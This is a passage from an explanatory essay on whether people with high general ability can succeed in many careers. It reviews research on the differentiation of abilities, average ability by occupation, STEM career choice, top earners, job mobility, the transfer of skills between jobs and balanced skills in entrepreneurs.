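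Broader reviews also favour the hypothesis. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, analysed 408 studies spanning a hundred years and found that average correlations decrease with ability. The decrease was about as large in old studies as in recent ones. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants, and most of the studies supported the hypothesis for both children and adults. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the effect at all ages among 4,129 Germans who took Wechsler tests. The effect was particularly large in young adults, the group most likely to be choosing a career.

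The effect isn't clear in every sample. *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence* (Breit, Brunner and Preckel, 2020) found it in 7,127 American students but found little sign of it in 1,506 German ones. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) studied British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 and found differences that were always in the predicted direction but mostly too small to be statistically significant. Overall, the evidence suggests that the effect is real but that its size depends on the tests and the people taking them.

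#### How tests can create the effect

Tucker-Drob showed with simulated data that the difficulty of a test can produce the same pattern even when abilities are equally related at every level. If a test has too many easy questions, a large difference in ability among the most able people produces only a small difference in the number of correct answers. The relationship between general ability and the score then flattens at the top, as the hypothesis predicts. If a test has too many hard questions, the relationship flattens at the bottom, and abilities seem to become more closely related as ability rises.

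A ceiling therefore makes the correlations among able people look weaker, as well as making each person's profile look flatter.

To avoid this, Tucker-Drob used scores that account for the difficulty of each question, so that a gap of ten points means the same anywhere on the scale. He found no bunching at the top or bottom of the scales. The results were very similar when he included only people within one standard deviation of the average, where the tests have plenty of questions of suitable difficulty.

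Another possible cause is that the tests measure able people less reliably. Deary and colleagues found that five of the eight tests were slightly more reliable for the higher-ability group, and that only the numerical test was less reliable, by a small amount.

Circumstances that lower some people's scores on every test are harder to rule out. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people who are affected to different degrees by illness, low motivation or trouble with the language of the test. Someone with a fever does badly on every test, so the low scorers include people whose results are all poor for the same reason. This raises the correlations among low scorers even if their abilities are organised no differently from anyone else's. Careful scaling of the questions does not remove the problem. The simulation shows that disturbances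 could produce the effect, but not how much of it they account for.

### Weaker correlations do not require more uneven abilities

The differentiation hypothesis holds that correlations between abilities are weaker among people with high general ability. Weaker correlations can arise in two ways, only one of which makes a person's abilities more uneven, so the hypothesis alone doesn't show that able people are more specialised. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes the natural reading that they are, in which some people with high general ability are especially good with numbers, for example, while those with low general ability are more alike across the board.

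Correlations between abilities could be weaker among more able people for two reasons. Specific strengths and weaknesses may grow as general ability rises, which would make able people's profiles more uneven. Or they may stay the same size while differences in general ability affect scores less. Correlations would then fall because less of the variation is shared, but the typical gap between a person's mathematical and verbal scores would not change.

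Tucker-Drob's model describes the second possibility. The specific part, *u*, has the same variance at every level of general ability. If two tests have the same *λ₁* and *λ₂*, the difference between a person's scores on them depends only on the two specific parts. A negative *λ₂* is therefore evidence that scores rise more slowly with general ability at higher levels, but not that people with high general ability have more uneven profiles. Their profiles could still be more uneven if the slowing is greater on some tests than on others.

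More direct evidence from a study of American schoolchildren supports the opposite conclusion. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) used data on 17,979 children who were tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and the ability to switch between rules when sorting cards. The statistical model separated general ability from an ability specific to each kind of test.

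Of the 34 estimates of *λ₂*, 26 were negative and two were positive, and the average was about −.07. The model also allowed the effect of each specific ability to depend on general ability, and in 23 of 34 cases the specific ability mattered less for children with higher general ability. In second-grade reading, for example, one extra standard deviation of specific reading ability added .59 standard deviations to the score of a child whose general ability was one standard deviation below average, about .38 for a child at the average, and .17 for a child one standard deviation above it.

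Bardach and colleagues interpret this as evidence that specific skills can partly make up for low general ability. The result also implies that specific strengths and weaknesses had less effect on the scores of the more able children, so their profiles on these tests would tend to be more even.

Test difficulty may explain part of this result, because a ceiling on scores would reduce the effects of general and specific ability alike. A ceiling is most plausible for the card-sorting task, whose original version the survey replaced in second grade because most children would have found it too easy. But estimates of *λ₂* for the new version were also clearly negative. The two positive estimates came from the start of kindergarten, when some of the questions may have been too hard. The study also used only one test for each kind of ability, and its participants were children, whose abilities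 may still have been separating.

The same data suggest that schooling contributes to this separation. At the start of kindergarten, a specific mathematical ability explained almost none of the differences in mathematics scores. By fourth grade, it explained about 17% of them for a child of average general ability, while general ability remained about as important. This fits the economists' argument that people become different partly through what they learn. A person's profile can therefore become more uneven without any change in their overall level.

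### How broad an able person's talents are

Even if differentiation is real, it only modestly reduces how many things an able person can do well. Under the German estimate with a *λ₁* of .7, someone two standard deviations above average in general ability has an expected score on any one test of 1.26 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.40 without differentiation. Their chance of being above average on the test falls from about 97% to 96%, and their chance of being in the top 2% falls from about 20% to 15%. They would still be good at nearly everything the tests measure, but outstanding at somewhat fewer things.

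Selection matters more for people known for one exceptional talent. In the earlier table, the average verbal ability of the top 1% in mathematics is about at the cutoff for the top 3%. For the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics, it is about at the cutoff for the top 0.3%. So people with more mathematical talent are, on average, better qualified for verbal careers, but their verbal ability is also further behind their mathematical ability. If earnings depended equally on ability in both kinds of work, the most mathematically talented would give up more earnings by choosing a verbal career, even though they would be better at it than almost anyone else.

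## Whether higher ability widens the range of careers people enter

A career is open to someone if they could get into it and do the work adequately, whether or not they choose it. People with high general ability do well on nearly every kind of mental test, so more careers should be open to them. But they may still enter a narrow range of careers if most of them want the same jobs. In a town where the only occupations are law, teaching and packing, able people might be qualified for all three but all become lawyers, while the least able could only be packers. Both groups would then enter just one occupation, even though able people had more open to them.

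### Average ability in 360 occupations

The most detailed recent estimates of ability by occupation come from Wolfram (2023), *(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy*, which used Understanding Society, a UK survey of more than 40,000 households that began in 2009. Between 2011 and 2013, people aged 16 or over took five short tests, which included recalling a list of words, completing number series and naming as many animals as possible in a minute. Wolfram left out vets, who did far better than any other occupation at naming animals. He combined the scores, adjusted for age, into one measure of general ability on the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The survey had both a score and an occupation for 29,036 people.

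That is too few to estimate 360 averages separately, because a fifth of the occupations had fewer than about 17 people each. Wolfram therefore combined each occupation's average in the survey with a prediction from experts' ratings of what the job requires:

estimate = *γ* × survey average + (1 − *γ*) × prediction

The weight on the survey average, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when that average is more precise. If eight people in a rare occupation averaged 104, the prediction was 110 and *γ* was .4, the estimate would be 107.6. The estimates for rare occupations therefore reflect both what experts think of the job and how the people in it scored.

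The estimated averages run from 87 for packers, bottlers, canners and fillers to 114 for physical scientists. Lawyers, engineers and statisticians are near the top and cleaners near the bottom. But someone's job is only a rough guide to their ability, because about 24% of the variance in ability is between occupations and 76% is within them. This implies a standard deviation of about 13 points within a typical occupation, not much less than the 15 in the whole population. If packers and physical scientists both had that spread, about 16% of the packers would score above 100 and about 14% of the physical scientists would score below it, some of them only because short tests are imprecise.

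Wolfram lists earlier estimates of the share of variation in ability that lies between occupations, which range from 18% to 51%. The highest comes from white American soldiers in the Second World War. The lowest come from long-running American surveys, including one of people who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Leaving out dropouts would make occupations in that survey look more alike in ability. Wolfram can't fully explain the differences between estimates, but suggests that unrepresentative samples, differences between countries and the decline of manufacturing may all have contributed. The British figure corresponds to a correlation of .49 between occupation and ability, the same as Edwards and DeYoung found among Americans.

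### The asymmetry argument

Wolfram also found that occupations with higher average ability tended to have a smaller spread of ability among their workers, with a correlation of −.28 between average and spread. Psychologists had noticed this pattern among American soldiers in the 1940s, and Arthur Jensen, who studied the g factor, later took it as evidence that most occupations require a minimum level of intelligence.

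The reasoning is that an able person can take almost any job. Some take undemanding ones, perhaps as a stepping stone or because they don't know of anything better, so ability varies widely among people in those jobs. It varies less in demanding jobs, which exclude people who could not cope with them. If this is right, extra ability opens more careers to a person without closing any.

A similar asymmetry appears in earnings. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) compared the test scores of Finnish military conscripts with their earnings at ages 35 to 45. The middle 50% of scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution, but only 0.9 among the highest earners. So there were high-scoring men at every level of earnings, but few low-scoring men among the top earners.

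The British evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the Finnish. A correlation of −.28 means that an occupation's average ability explains only about 8% of the differences in spread. The correlation would be much stronger if every occupation had a sharp minimum, although small samples also weaken it. The sociologists Hauser and Huang, whom Wolfram cites, found little or no such relationship in American surveys.

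Wolfram's method could also have exaggerated the pattern. The correlation of −.28 comes from estimates that use the experts' ratings. Without those ratings it is weaker, at −.19, but still negative. The ratings made a far larger difference for some personality traits. For example, the correlation between the average and the spread of extraversion was .05 without them and .50 with them.

### Other explanations for the asymmetry

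#### Test ceilings

A ceiling on test scores would make the spread within high-ability occupations look too small. Wolfram tried to prevent this by ranking everyone and fitting the ranks to a bell curve. This corrects the shape of the distribution, but it can't separate two people who got the same score. Still, Wolfram reports noticeable ceilings for several personality measures but not for ability. A ceiling is also unlikely to explain all of the narrowing in Finland, where the top 1% of earners scored at only about the 80th percentile on average.

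#### Credentials

Employers and professional bodies usually select people by qualifications rather than ability tests. This could produce the asymmetry even if everyone could do the work. Suppose anyone could practise law competently, but everyone applies to law school and the schools take the 20% with the best exam results. If exam results correlate at .6 with general ability, lawyers will have an average IQ of about 113 and a standard deviation of about 12.7. A strict minimum IQ of 100 would give almost the same average (112) but a much smaller standard deviation of about 9.

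In the first case, a shortage of places rather than a lack of capability keeps most people out of law, and about 16% of lawyers have below-average ability. In the second, half the population can't become lawyers because they could not do the job.

Wolfram found that people in the same occupation were more alike in ability than in years of education, which suggests that credentials are not the whole explanation. But years of education are a crude measure of credentials, since a history degree may take as long as an engineering degree without qualifying someone as an engineer.

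#### Pay and prestige

In Wolfram's estimates, the average ability of an occupation's workers is strongly correlated with its pay, status and prestige. Earlier researchers found correlations of .8 to .9 with status and prestige. Most people would like a well-paid and respected job, so competition can raise the ability of those who get one well above what the work requires. We therefore can't tell from physical scientists' average of 114 how much ability their work requires.

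Pay also explains why few very able people are packers. Packing is open to them, but they can get jobs that pay more. Average ability therefore differs more between occupations than it would if every job paid the same.

#### Family background

Wolfram found only a slight tendency for people in the same occupation to have similarly educated parents, measured by the highest level of education either parent had reached. The tendency would be stronger if parents' money and contacts decided who entered the best occupations, but parental education may miss much of the effect of either.

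Demanding work may also have improved test scores in the British survey, which recorded ability and occupation at around the same time. Wolfram cites research suggesting that this effect is small. The effect can't explain the Finnish pattern, because the men took their tests years before the researchers measured their earnings.

Whether a career suits someone also depends on more than ability. For each of the nine other traits that Wolfram studied, such as openness, willingness to take risks and patience in waiting for rewards, less than 10% of the variance lay between occupations. Combining general ability with five personality traits gave a joint measure of about .50, compared with .24 for ability alone on the same scale. That is almost exactly what the six separate figures would produce if the traits were unrelated. So personality adds to the differences between occupations, but this result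 gives little reason to think that occupations need special combinations of ability and personality.

Overall, the evidence makes it likely that more careers are open to able people. It is much weaker evidence of how many careers are closed to others because they could not do the work, rather than because they could not get a place. Wolfram's figures describe the ability of people in each occupation, so they don't show how many different occupations able people enter.

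### Choosing among open careers

Able people often turn down a career that is open to them. Wang, Eccles and Kenny (2013), in *Not Lack of Ability but More Choice*, followed 1,490 Americans from their last year of high school to age 33 and recorded whether they worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). All had completed a four-year degree by then. The researchers compared two groups who were equally good at mathematics but differed in verbal ability. The SAT averages in the table come from the University of Pittsburgh's *Women With Both High Math and Verbal Ability*, and the percentages come from a psychology textbook, W. W. Norton's *The Case of STEM/EMCP*.

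| Group | Average SAT mathematics | Average SAT verbal | Entered STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mathematics, high verbal | 720 | 696 | 34% |
| High mathematics, moderate verbal | 721 | 655 | 49% |

The group with higher overall ability was less likely to enter STEM, although they could presumably have done the work just as well. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because people who are good at both subjects have more careers to choose from, so fewer of them enter any particular one.

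But "moderate" verbal ability means an average of 655 out of 800, which should be enough for law, teaching or journalism, so both groups probably had much the same careers open to them. The first group's extra 41 verbal points may have made verbal careers more attractive without opening any new ones, as economists' theory of comparative advantage would predict. The first group scored only 24 points higher in mathematics than on verbal tasks, compared with 66 points for the second group, so the second group had a clearer reason to choose a mathematical career. The study can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the first group had more options.

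The difference may partly reflect sex, because women made up 63% of the first group and a minority of the second, and they may avoid or leave STEM for reasons unrelated to their verbal ability, such as discrimination. But sex would need to have a large effect to explain the whole difference. If women made up 30% of the second group and verbal ability had no effect, about 63% of the men and 17% of the women in each group would have to enter STEM to produce the percentages in the table.

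#### Relative strength and breadth

Other research on women in STEM supports an effect of relative strength. Wang and Degol (2013), in *Motivational pathways to STEM career choices*, describe a study of people with high mathematical ability who had planned to take a degree in mathematics or science. Many of the women switched to subjects such as law, and high verbal ability predicted the switch. According to *Math and language gender stereotypes*, an international study of 15-year-olds found that girls who were good at mathematics were more likely than boys to be even better at reading. This difference largely explained why fewer girls intended to pursue mathematical careers.

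*Breadth-Based Models of Women's Underrepresentation in STEM Fields* uses both relative strength and breadth of ability to explain career choice. It suggests that teenagers with one outstanding ability come to think of themselves as, for example, "a maths person", and have little doubt about what to do. Those who are equally good at several things have no such obvious identity, so they take longer to decide and their interests influence the choice more. If so, improving the mathematics of girls who are already good at it may do little to bring more of them into STEM. Cardador, Damian and Wiegand (2020), in *Does More Mean Less?*, similarly propose that girls who are keen on science are less likely to choose it if they are also keen on other things.

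#### Interests and values in people with even profiles

Wang, Ye and Degol (2016), in *Who Chooses STEM Careers?*, tested whether interests matter more when a person's abilities are even. They used the same national survey as the 2013 study, so the two studies probably share many participants. This time they started in ninth grade, at about age 14, and included people who never went to university. They sorted 2,540 students into three groups by their test scores, then looked at what predicted a STEM career at about age 33.

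| Ability profile in ninth grade | Students | In STEM at about 33 | Abilities, interests and values that clearly predicted STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in verbal, mathematics and science | 761 | 23.2% | Valuing science, caring less about altruism, confidence in mathematics |
| Low verbal, moderate mathematics and science | 1,113 | 12.5% | Mathematics score, valuing mathematics |
| Low in all three | 666 | 6.4% | Confidence in mathematics |

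The evenly able students were the most likely to enter STEM, but they were also much better at mathematics than the others. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier study, which compared people with equal mathematical ability. Higher overall ability seems to make a STEM career more likely, while higher verbal ability seems to make it less likely among people equally good at mathematics.

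Even in the high group, more than three-quarters chose careers outside STEM. An increase of one standard deviation in how much they valued science multiplied their odds of a STEM career by 1.59. The same increase in altruism, defined as wanting to help their community and correct social injustice, multiplied the odds by 0.61. Both effects were close to zero in the group with low verbal scores, where mathematics scores mattered instead. Wang and colleagues conclude that people with uneven abilities tend to choose work that uses their strengths, while people whose abilities are uniformly high are freer to follow their interests.

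The evidence is better for the second half of this conclusion than for the first. The effects of valuing science and of altruism differ between the two groups by more than chance would easily explain. But scoring one standard deviation higher in mathematics multiplied the odds by 1.84 in the uneven group and by 1.25 in the high group, and the margins of error are so wide that the true effects could be equal. The study also had no group with high but uneven abilities, so it can't show whether the high group followed their interests because their abilities were even or because their abilities were high.

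Having more educated parents may help people enter careers that their low test scores would otherwise make difficult. In the group with low scores in all three subjects, having more educated parents roughly tripled the odds of a STEM career, while in the other groups it had no clear effect. This result is uncertain because at most a few dozen people in the low-scoring group entered STEM.

Interests seem to influence choices well before people start work. *Gender differences in the intention to study math increase with math performance* reports the share of American high school students who took certain courses in engineering, computing and mathematics. Among boys, the share rose from about 7% of those weakest in mathematics to 25% of the strongest, while among girls it rose only from about 7% to 10%. Whatever the reasons, most of the strongest students of both sexes did not take the courses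 for which they were best qualified.

### Ability among the highest earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service at 18 or 19. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, despite earning about twice as much as the men in the top 2–3%. If ability opened the best-paid careers and people always chose the highest pay, we would expect the highest earners to be the most able.

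An average only one standard deviation above the mean is unsurprising. If ability and earnings correlated at .4 and both followed bell curves, the top 1% of earners would average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average only 0.51 above it, so ability should have risen across the top tenth of earners. Unexpectedly, it hardly rose at all.

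Ability also seems to vary widely around the average for the highest earners. The Finnish data suggest a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 within this group. If so, about 8% of them would be more than two standard deviations above the average man, which is more than three times the share in the whole population. Another 8% would be below the average man.

The plateau describes how able the highest earners are, so it doesn't show how much the most able people earn. Many very able men might have chosen research or public service over finance. They would be missing from the highest earners even though the best-paid careers were open to them. If this fully explained the plateau, ability should keep rising with occupational prestige, since research and the law are highly respected. In Sweden, ability also levelled off at high prestige, though less clearly, so able men's preference for respected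 but lower-paid work can explain at most part of the plateau.

According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), Keuschnigg and colleagues put more weight on luck, which they think plays a major role in very high pay, and on the social environment someone was born into. The study measured only cognitive ability, and only among Swedish men, so it can't rule out that top earners stand out in other ways, such as ambition or skill with people.

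The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö repeated the calculation with Finnish data and got almost identical results for the lower 90% of earners. But among the top 10%, average ability in Finland kept rising with earnings, and rose faster near the very top. In the top 1% of earners, 29% of the men scored in the highest of the Finnish military's nine ability bands. Terviö also compared the earnings of men at different ability levels, and found that earnings rose with ability across the whole range, most steeply among the most able.

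Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. One possible cause is that the countries divide income from work and income from capital differently, which would matter most for the very rich. Another is that Swedes took the test before their military service, so men who wanted to avoid it might have tried less hard. The nine-band scale is an unlikely cause, since Finland uses one too and Terviö got the same shape with much finer scores. The Finnish analysis is a preliminary draft, but it still casts doubt on the idea that ability generally stops mattering at high pay.

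Among Swedish accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in occupational prestige were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). A man with the typical ability of an accountant therefore probably has enough general ability to be a doctor or a judge, though he may lack the right profile of abilities, the interest or the qualifications.

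## Whether able people change careers or excel in several

Able people mostly don't change careers more often than others, even if they are qualified for more careers, although the evidence depends on what researchers count as a change. An accountant who joins another firm has only changed employer. If her own firm makes her its finance manager, she has been promoted, but official statistics may also record a new occupation. She has clearly started a second career only if she retrains as, say, a nurse.

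### How often able people move

Khashabi, Kretschmer and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Ability and Employee Mobility*, studied changes of employer among 288,487 Swedish men in firms with 5 to 50 employees. They took ability scores from the military test and controlled for pay, education and many other factors. A man who scored one standard deviation higher was 1.7% less likely to join another employer in the following year, a difference of only about a quarter of a percentage point on a yearly rate of roughly 14%. But men with degrees moved more often. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that an employer gradually learns how able someone is and rewards them for it, while other employers see only their qualifications.

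The study also found that men left more often if they had scored higher than their chief executive. The analysis holds each man's own ability constant, so it shows that among equally able men, those with less able chief executives left more often. Khashabi and colleagues conclude that able people tend to leave less able bosses, but the analysis doesn't show that the most able employees of any one boss are the most likely to leave.

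The study above measured changes of employer, so an electrician who moved from one small firm to another counted as a mover, but one who became a salesman at the same firm did not. *The Role of Skills and Wages in Early Career Occupation Mobility* (Csillag and Hermann, 2025) instead measured changes of occupation among 41,671 young Hungarian men without university degrees, who had taken mathematics and reading tests at 16 or 17. About 6% of the men changed occupation each quarter, and nearly half had done so at least once by the end of their seventh year of work.

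Mathematics scores had no clear relationship with how often the men left an occupation. Men in the top fifth of their occupation for reading left slightly more often than those in the middle fifth, by 0.4 percentage points per quarter. The scores better predicted where the men went. Among men leaving the same occupation, the top fifth in mathematics moved to occupations that typically paid about 4% more than the bottom fifth's new occupations. The sample leaves out the many able classmates who went to university. The study also divides work into 389 occupations, so some moves between them were probably small changes.

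*Multidimensional Skill Mismatch* (Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues, 2018) used data on 1,992 American men from 1978 to 2010. It counted a change of occupation only if the man also changed employer, which excludes promotions within a firm. About 16% of the men made such a change each year. The estimates imply that a man at the 90th percentile of ability was about 1.5 percentage points less likely to change occupation in a given year than a man of median ability with the same education, an equally demanding occupation and an equally good match to it. That figure adjusts for the tendency of well-matched people to stay longer. Without the adjustment, the difference is smaller and disappears after about eleven years in an occupation.

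Groes, Kircher and Manovskii (2015), in *The U-Shapes of Occupational Mobility*, appear to contradict this. Using records for the whole Danish population, they found that in most occupations the lowest and the highest earners were the most likely to leave. Low earners who left tended to move to worse-paid occupations, and high earners to better-paid ones. Their explanation is that people gradually discover how productive they are and move to an occupation that matches.

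But earnings are an imperfect measure of ability, because they also depend on experience, effort, luck and the employer. Csillag and Hermann had both pay and test scores for the same men, and found that pay predicted who would leave an occupation while test scores hardly did. They found no U shape either, since men who were well paid for their occupation left less often than others. Many of the Danish high earners' moves may also have been, in effect, promotions. An engineer who becomes the director of an engineering company has a new occupation and a higher salary, but still relies on much of what she already knew.

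There is little sign that able people change careers unusually often. This is weak evidence against versatility, because people with suitable work and rising pay have little reason to leave. Whether they could succeed in a new career depends on how much of their skill would still be useful there.

### How far skills transfer between occupations

Economists used to divide skills learned at work into general skills, which are useful everywhere, and skills that are useful only in one firm or occupation. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital*, proposed an intermediate category of task-specific skills, which are useful in any occupation with similar tasks. A nurse who has learned to calm frightened patients can use that skill as a paramedic, but not as a bookkeeper.

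To measure how similar two occupations are, Gathmann and Schönberg used German surveys that asked workers which tasks they did. If *qⱼ* is the share of workers in one occupation who do task *j*, and *pⱼ* is the share in another, the distance between the two occupations is

distance = 1 − Σ*qⱼpⱼ* / √(Σ*qⱼ*² × Σ*pⱼ*²)

The distance is 0 if the two occupations have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The table gives invented figures for the three careers considered earlier for Marta, the anaesthetist.

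| Share of workers who do the task | Anaesthetist | Medical device designer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | .90 | .90 | .50 |
| Operating equipment | .90 | .90 | 0 |
| Dealing with clients or patients | .60 | .30 | .75 |
| Writing documents | .30 | .60 | 1.00 |
| **Distance from anaesthetist** | **0** | **.04** | **.38** |

Gathmann and Schönberg found that people mostly move to occupations with similar tasks, and that this tendency strengthens as they gain experience. They estimate that task-specific skill accounts for up to 52% of a person's wage growth. If someone's salary rose from $40,000 to $60,000, for example, up to about $10,000 of the increase would come from skills they could use in a similar occupation but mostly couldn't use in a very different one.

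An earlier working paper by the same two economists comes close to measuring how well the same person does in two jobs. It reports that people's wages in their previous occupation predict their wages in the new one better when the two occupations require similar skills. General ability alone would not produce this pattern unless similar occupations also reward it to a similar degree. The pattern suggests that much of what makes someone successful in one occupation is useful only in related ones.

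The measure of distance probably makes distant careers look easier to enter than they are. Marta would start in law as a beginner, though a bright one, but counting her 15 years of experience in proportion to the similarity of the tasks would credit her with about nine years' experience in law. She and a lawyer both write documents, but they need different knowledge to do it, which a list of tasks does not capture.

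### Mismatch between a person's abilities and a job

The distance between occupations concerns skills people have already learned. Guvenen and colleagues ask instead how well a job suits a person's ability to learn. In their model, each occupation uses several skills, such as mathematical and verbal skill, and each skill with a certain intensity *r*. A worker whose ability to learn a skill is *A* gains

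*A* × *r* − *r*²/2

units of that skill in each period, leaving luck aside. More demanding jobs offer more to learn, but their training costs also rise. The gain is therefore greatest when the job's demands equal the worker's ability (*r* = *A*), and it falls by the same amount whether the job is too easy or too hard.

| Skill gained | Undemanding job (*r* = 2) | Demanding job (*r* = 4) | Very demanding job (*r* = 6) |
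|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker (*A* = 2) | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Able worker (*A* = 4) | 6 | 8 | 6 |

In this example, the able worker learns more in any of the three jobs than the average worker learns in the best one, but she still loses a quarter of her potential gain if she takes the wrong job. So a person can be versatile compared with other people and still have good reason to choose a career carefully.

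To test the model, Guvenen and colleagues ranked the 1,992 men on verbal, mathematical and social ability, and ranked their occupations by how much of each ability the work requires. Mismatch is the weighted average gap between the two sets of ranks. After ten years in an occupation, the worst-matched tenth of men earned 6.8% less than the best-matched tenth. Mismatch in earlier occupations also reduced current wages, by 9.4% for the worst-matched tenth compared with the best. So men with unsuitable first careers seem to have started their second ones at a disadvantage, presumably because they had learned less.

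The earnings advantage of high ability was larger than these losses. The same estimates imply that after ten years in an occupation, a man at the 90th percentile of ability earned about 21% more than a man of median ability in an equally demanding occupation. An able man in badly matched occupations throughout his career could therefore expect to earn slightly more than an average man who was always well matched.

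This seems to conflict with Nye and colleagues' finding that specific abilities do not predict performance better when they match the job's tasks. Part of the explanation may be that Guvenen and colleagues' measure of mismatch combines a worker's overall level of ability with his profile of strengths. A man at the 90th percentile in every ability who works in an occupation at the 50th percentile in every requirement counts as badly mismatched because the job is too easy for him, even though his strengths are in exactly the right proportions. The results may therefore be due as much to able people doing undemanding work as to mathematical people doing verbal work.

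Career changes tended to correct the mismatch. Men who were far overqualified in mathematics (at the 90th percentile of overqualification) moved, on average, to occupations that ranked 28 percentile points higher in mathematical demands. Their new occupations also had higher verbal demands, and overqualification in mathematics raised the verbal demands of a man's next occupation more than verbal overqualification did. Many of the moves were therefore towards more demanding work in general, rather than from one kind of demanding work to another. Some of this would happen even if men changed occupations at random, because almost any move from a very undemanding occupation is to a more demanding one.

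The measure of social ability is weak because it comes from two questionnaires, one on self-esteem and one on how much control people feel they have over their lives, and neither tests how well someone deals with others. This may be why social mismatch appeared to matter much less than the other two kinds.

### How quickly skills adjust to a new job

Someone who starts a second career without the skills it requires may be able to acquire them. In *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020) built a model in which skills grow when people use them and decline when they don't, and fitted it to data from the same American survey.

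The model has three kinds of specialised skill (cognitive, manual and interpersonal), plus a general efficiency that is equally useful in every job. Each specialised skill moves towards the level the job requires, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

change in skill = *γ* × (job's requirement − worker's skill)

The speed, *γ*, can differ between skills, and between learning and forgetting. Suppose a new job requires more manual and cognitive skill than a person has, and the manual gap halves every two years while the cognitive gap halves every ten. After five years, the person will have closed 82% of the manual gap but only 29% of the cognitive gap.

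Those speeds are invented, but the order matches what Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017) reported in an earlier version of the paper. Manual skills adjust quickly in both directions. Cognitive skills adjust much more slowly and pay much more, and interpersonal skills hardly change over a working life. Having too little cognitive skill for a job is also far more costly than having too much.

An able person who wants a second career already has what other people would find slowest to acquire, and she would lose it only slowly in a job that didn't use it. Her hands-on skills would fade sooner. If Marta spent ten years designing medical devices, she would probably still understand a difficult case quickly, but she would need retraining before she could safely put in a breathing tube. If the new career depended on persuading people and she was bad at it, her intelligence would not make up for that,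 and experience would help little.

Lise and Postel-Vinay (2018) estimate that people entering the labour market have, on average, much higher cognitive and interpersonal skills than most jobs require, while their manual skills are about what those jobs require. The average entrant therefore has enough cognitive skill for most jobs, and high ability makes the greatest difference to which of the few demanding careers a person can take up.

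However, the model makes moves between those careers look easier than they are. It treats cognitive skill as a single quantity and leaves out the years of study needed to move from one profession to the other, so a judge who became a surgeon would count as fully qualified from the first day, apart from her manual skills. The model is better at explaining why a cleaner can't easily become a judge than why a surgeon can't.

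Guvenen and colleagues also found that being underqualified for a current job reduced wages about four times as much as being overqualified did. But unlike Lise and Postel-Vinay, they estimated that past overqualification reduced later wages about as much as past underqualification did. Their comparison left out the men's overall ability, which is closely related to being overqualified, so it can't settle the disagreement.

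### Balanced skills in entrepreneurs

Some work rewards people for being good at several things. The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Entrepreneurship* (2005) that founding a business is the main example, because a founder has to deal with the product, the customers, the staff and the accounts. An employee can rely on colleagues for whatever they do badly.

In the simplest version of his theory, a person has two skills, *x₁* and *x₂*. An employee earns the larger of the two. An entrepreneur earns *λ* times the smaller, where *λ* is the market value of combining skills. Suppose *λ* is 1.3. Anna, who has 10 units of engineering skill and 4 of selling, would earn 10 as an employee and 5.2 as a founder. Ben, who has 7 units of each, would earn 7 as an employee and 9.1 as a founder. Ben would therefore do better to start a business and Anna to take a job, although she would still earn more than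 he does.

If both were twice as skilled at everything, all four incomes would double and neither decision would change. In this theory, a person's balance of skills determines whether they become an entrepreneur, and their overall skill level affects only how much they earn.

Lazear tested the theory on about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. Those who had held a greater variety of roles or taken a wider range of courses were more likely to have started a business. But people who already intend to found a company may seek out varied experience, and restless people may both change roles often and dislike working for others.

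Later studies give some support to these alternatives. *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur* (Silva, 2007) followed Italian workers over time and found that gaining experience in more fields did not make a person more likely to become an entrepreneur. *Entrepreneurs, Jacks of All Trades or Hobos?* (Åstebro and Thompson, 2011) surveyed Canadian inventors and members of the public. The inventors who became entrepreneurs had more varied work histories, but people with varied histories had lower household incomes. The lower incomes are easier to explain if people varied their work because they liked variety than if breadth was a profitable investment.

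Work histories are therefore a poor measure of balance, and test scores from before people start work are a better one. Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis (2010), in *If You Are So Smart, Why Aren't You an Entrepreneur?*, used such scores from the American survey that began in 1979. They found that general ability raised earnings more for entrepreneurs than for employees, and that evenly balanced abilities raised earnings only for entrepreneurs. This is the best evidence for Lazear's theory, and it identifies a kind of work in which balance is itself an advantage. It probably makes entrepreneurship look somewhat more rewarding than it is, because businesses that fail quickly contribute few years of earnings to the data.

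Founding a company is one career that requires moderate skill in several fields, so a successful founder has not necessarily mastered several careers. For example, she needs to understand accounts well enough to notice that something is wrong, and can then hire an accountant.

### Eminent scientists with other pursuits

A few people reach a high level in two professions. Alexander Borodin was a professor of chemistry in St Petersburg and also one of Russia's leading composers. He worked on his opera *Prince Igor* for about eighteen years and left it unfinished when he died, which illustrates how dividing one's time can slow the work. Herbert Simon won both the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the Nobel prize in economics. Much of his work in both fields concerned how people and machines make decisions, so it may have been more similar across the two fields than the prizes suggest.

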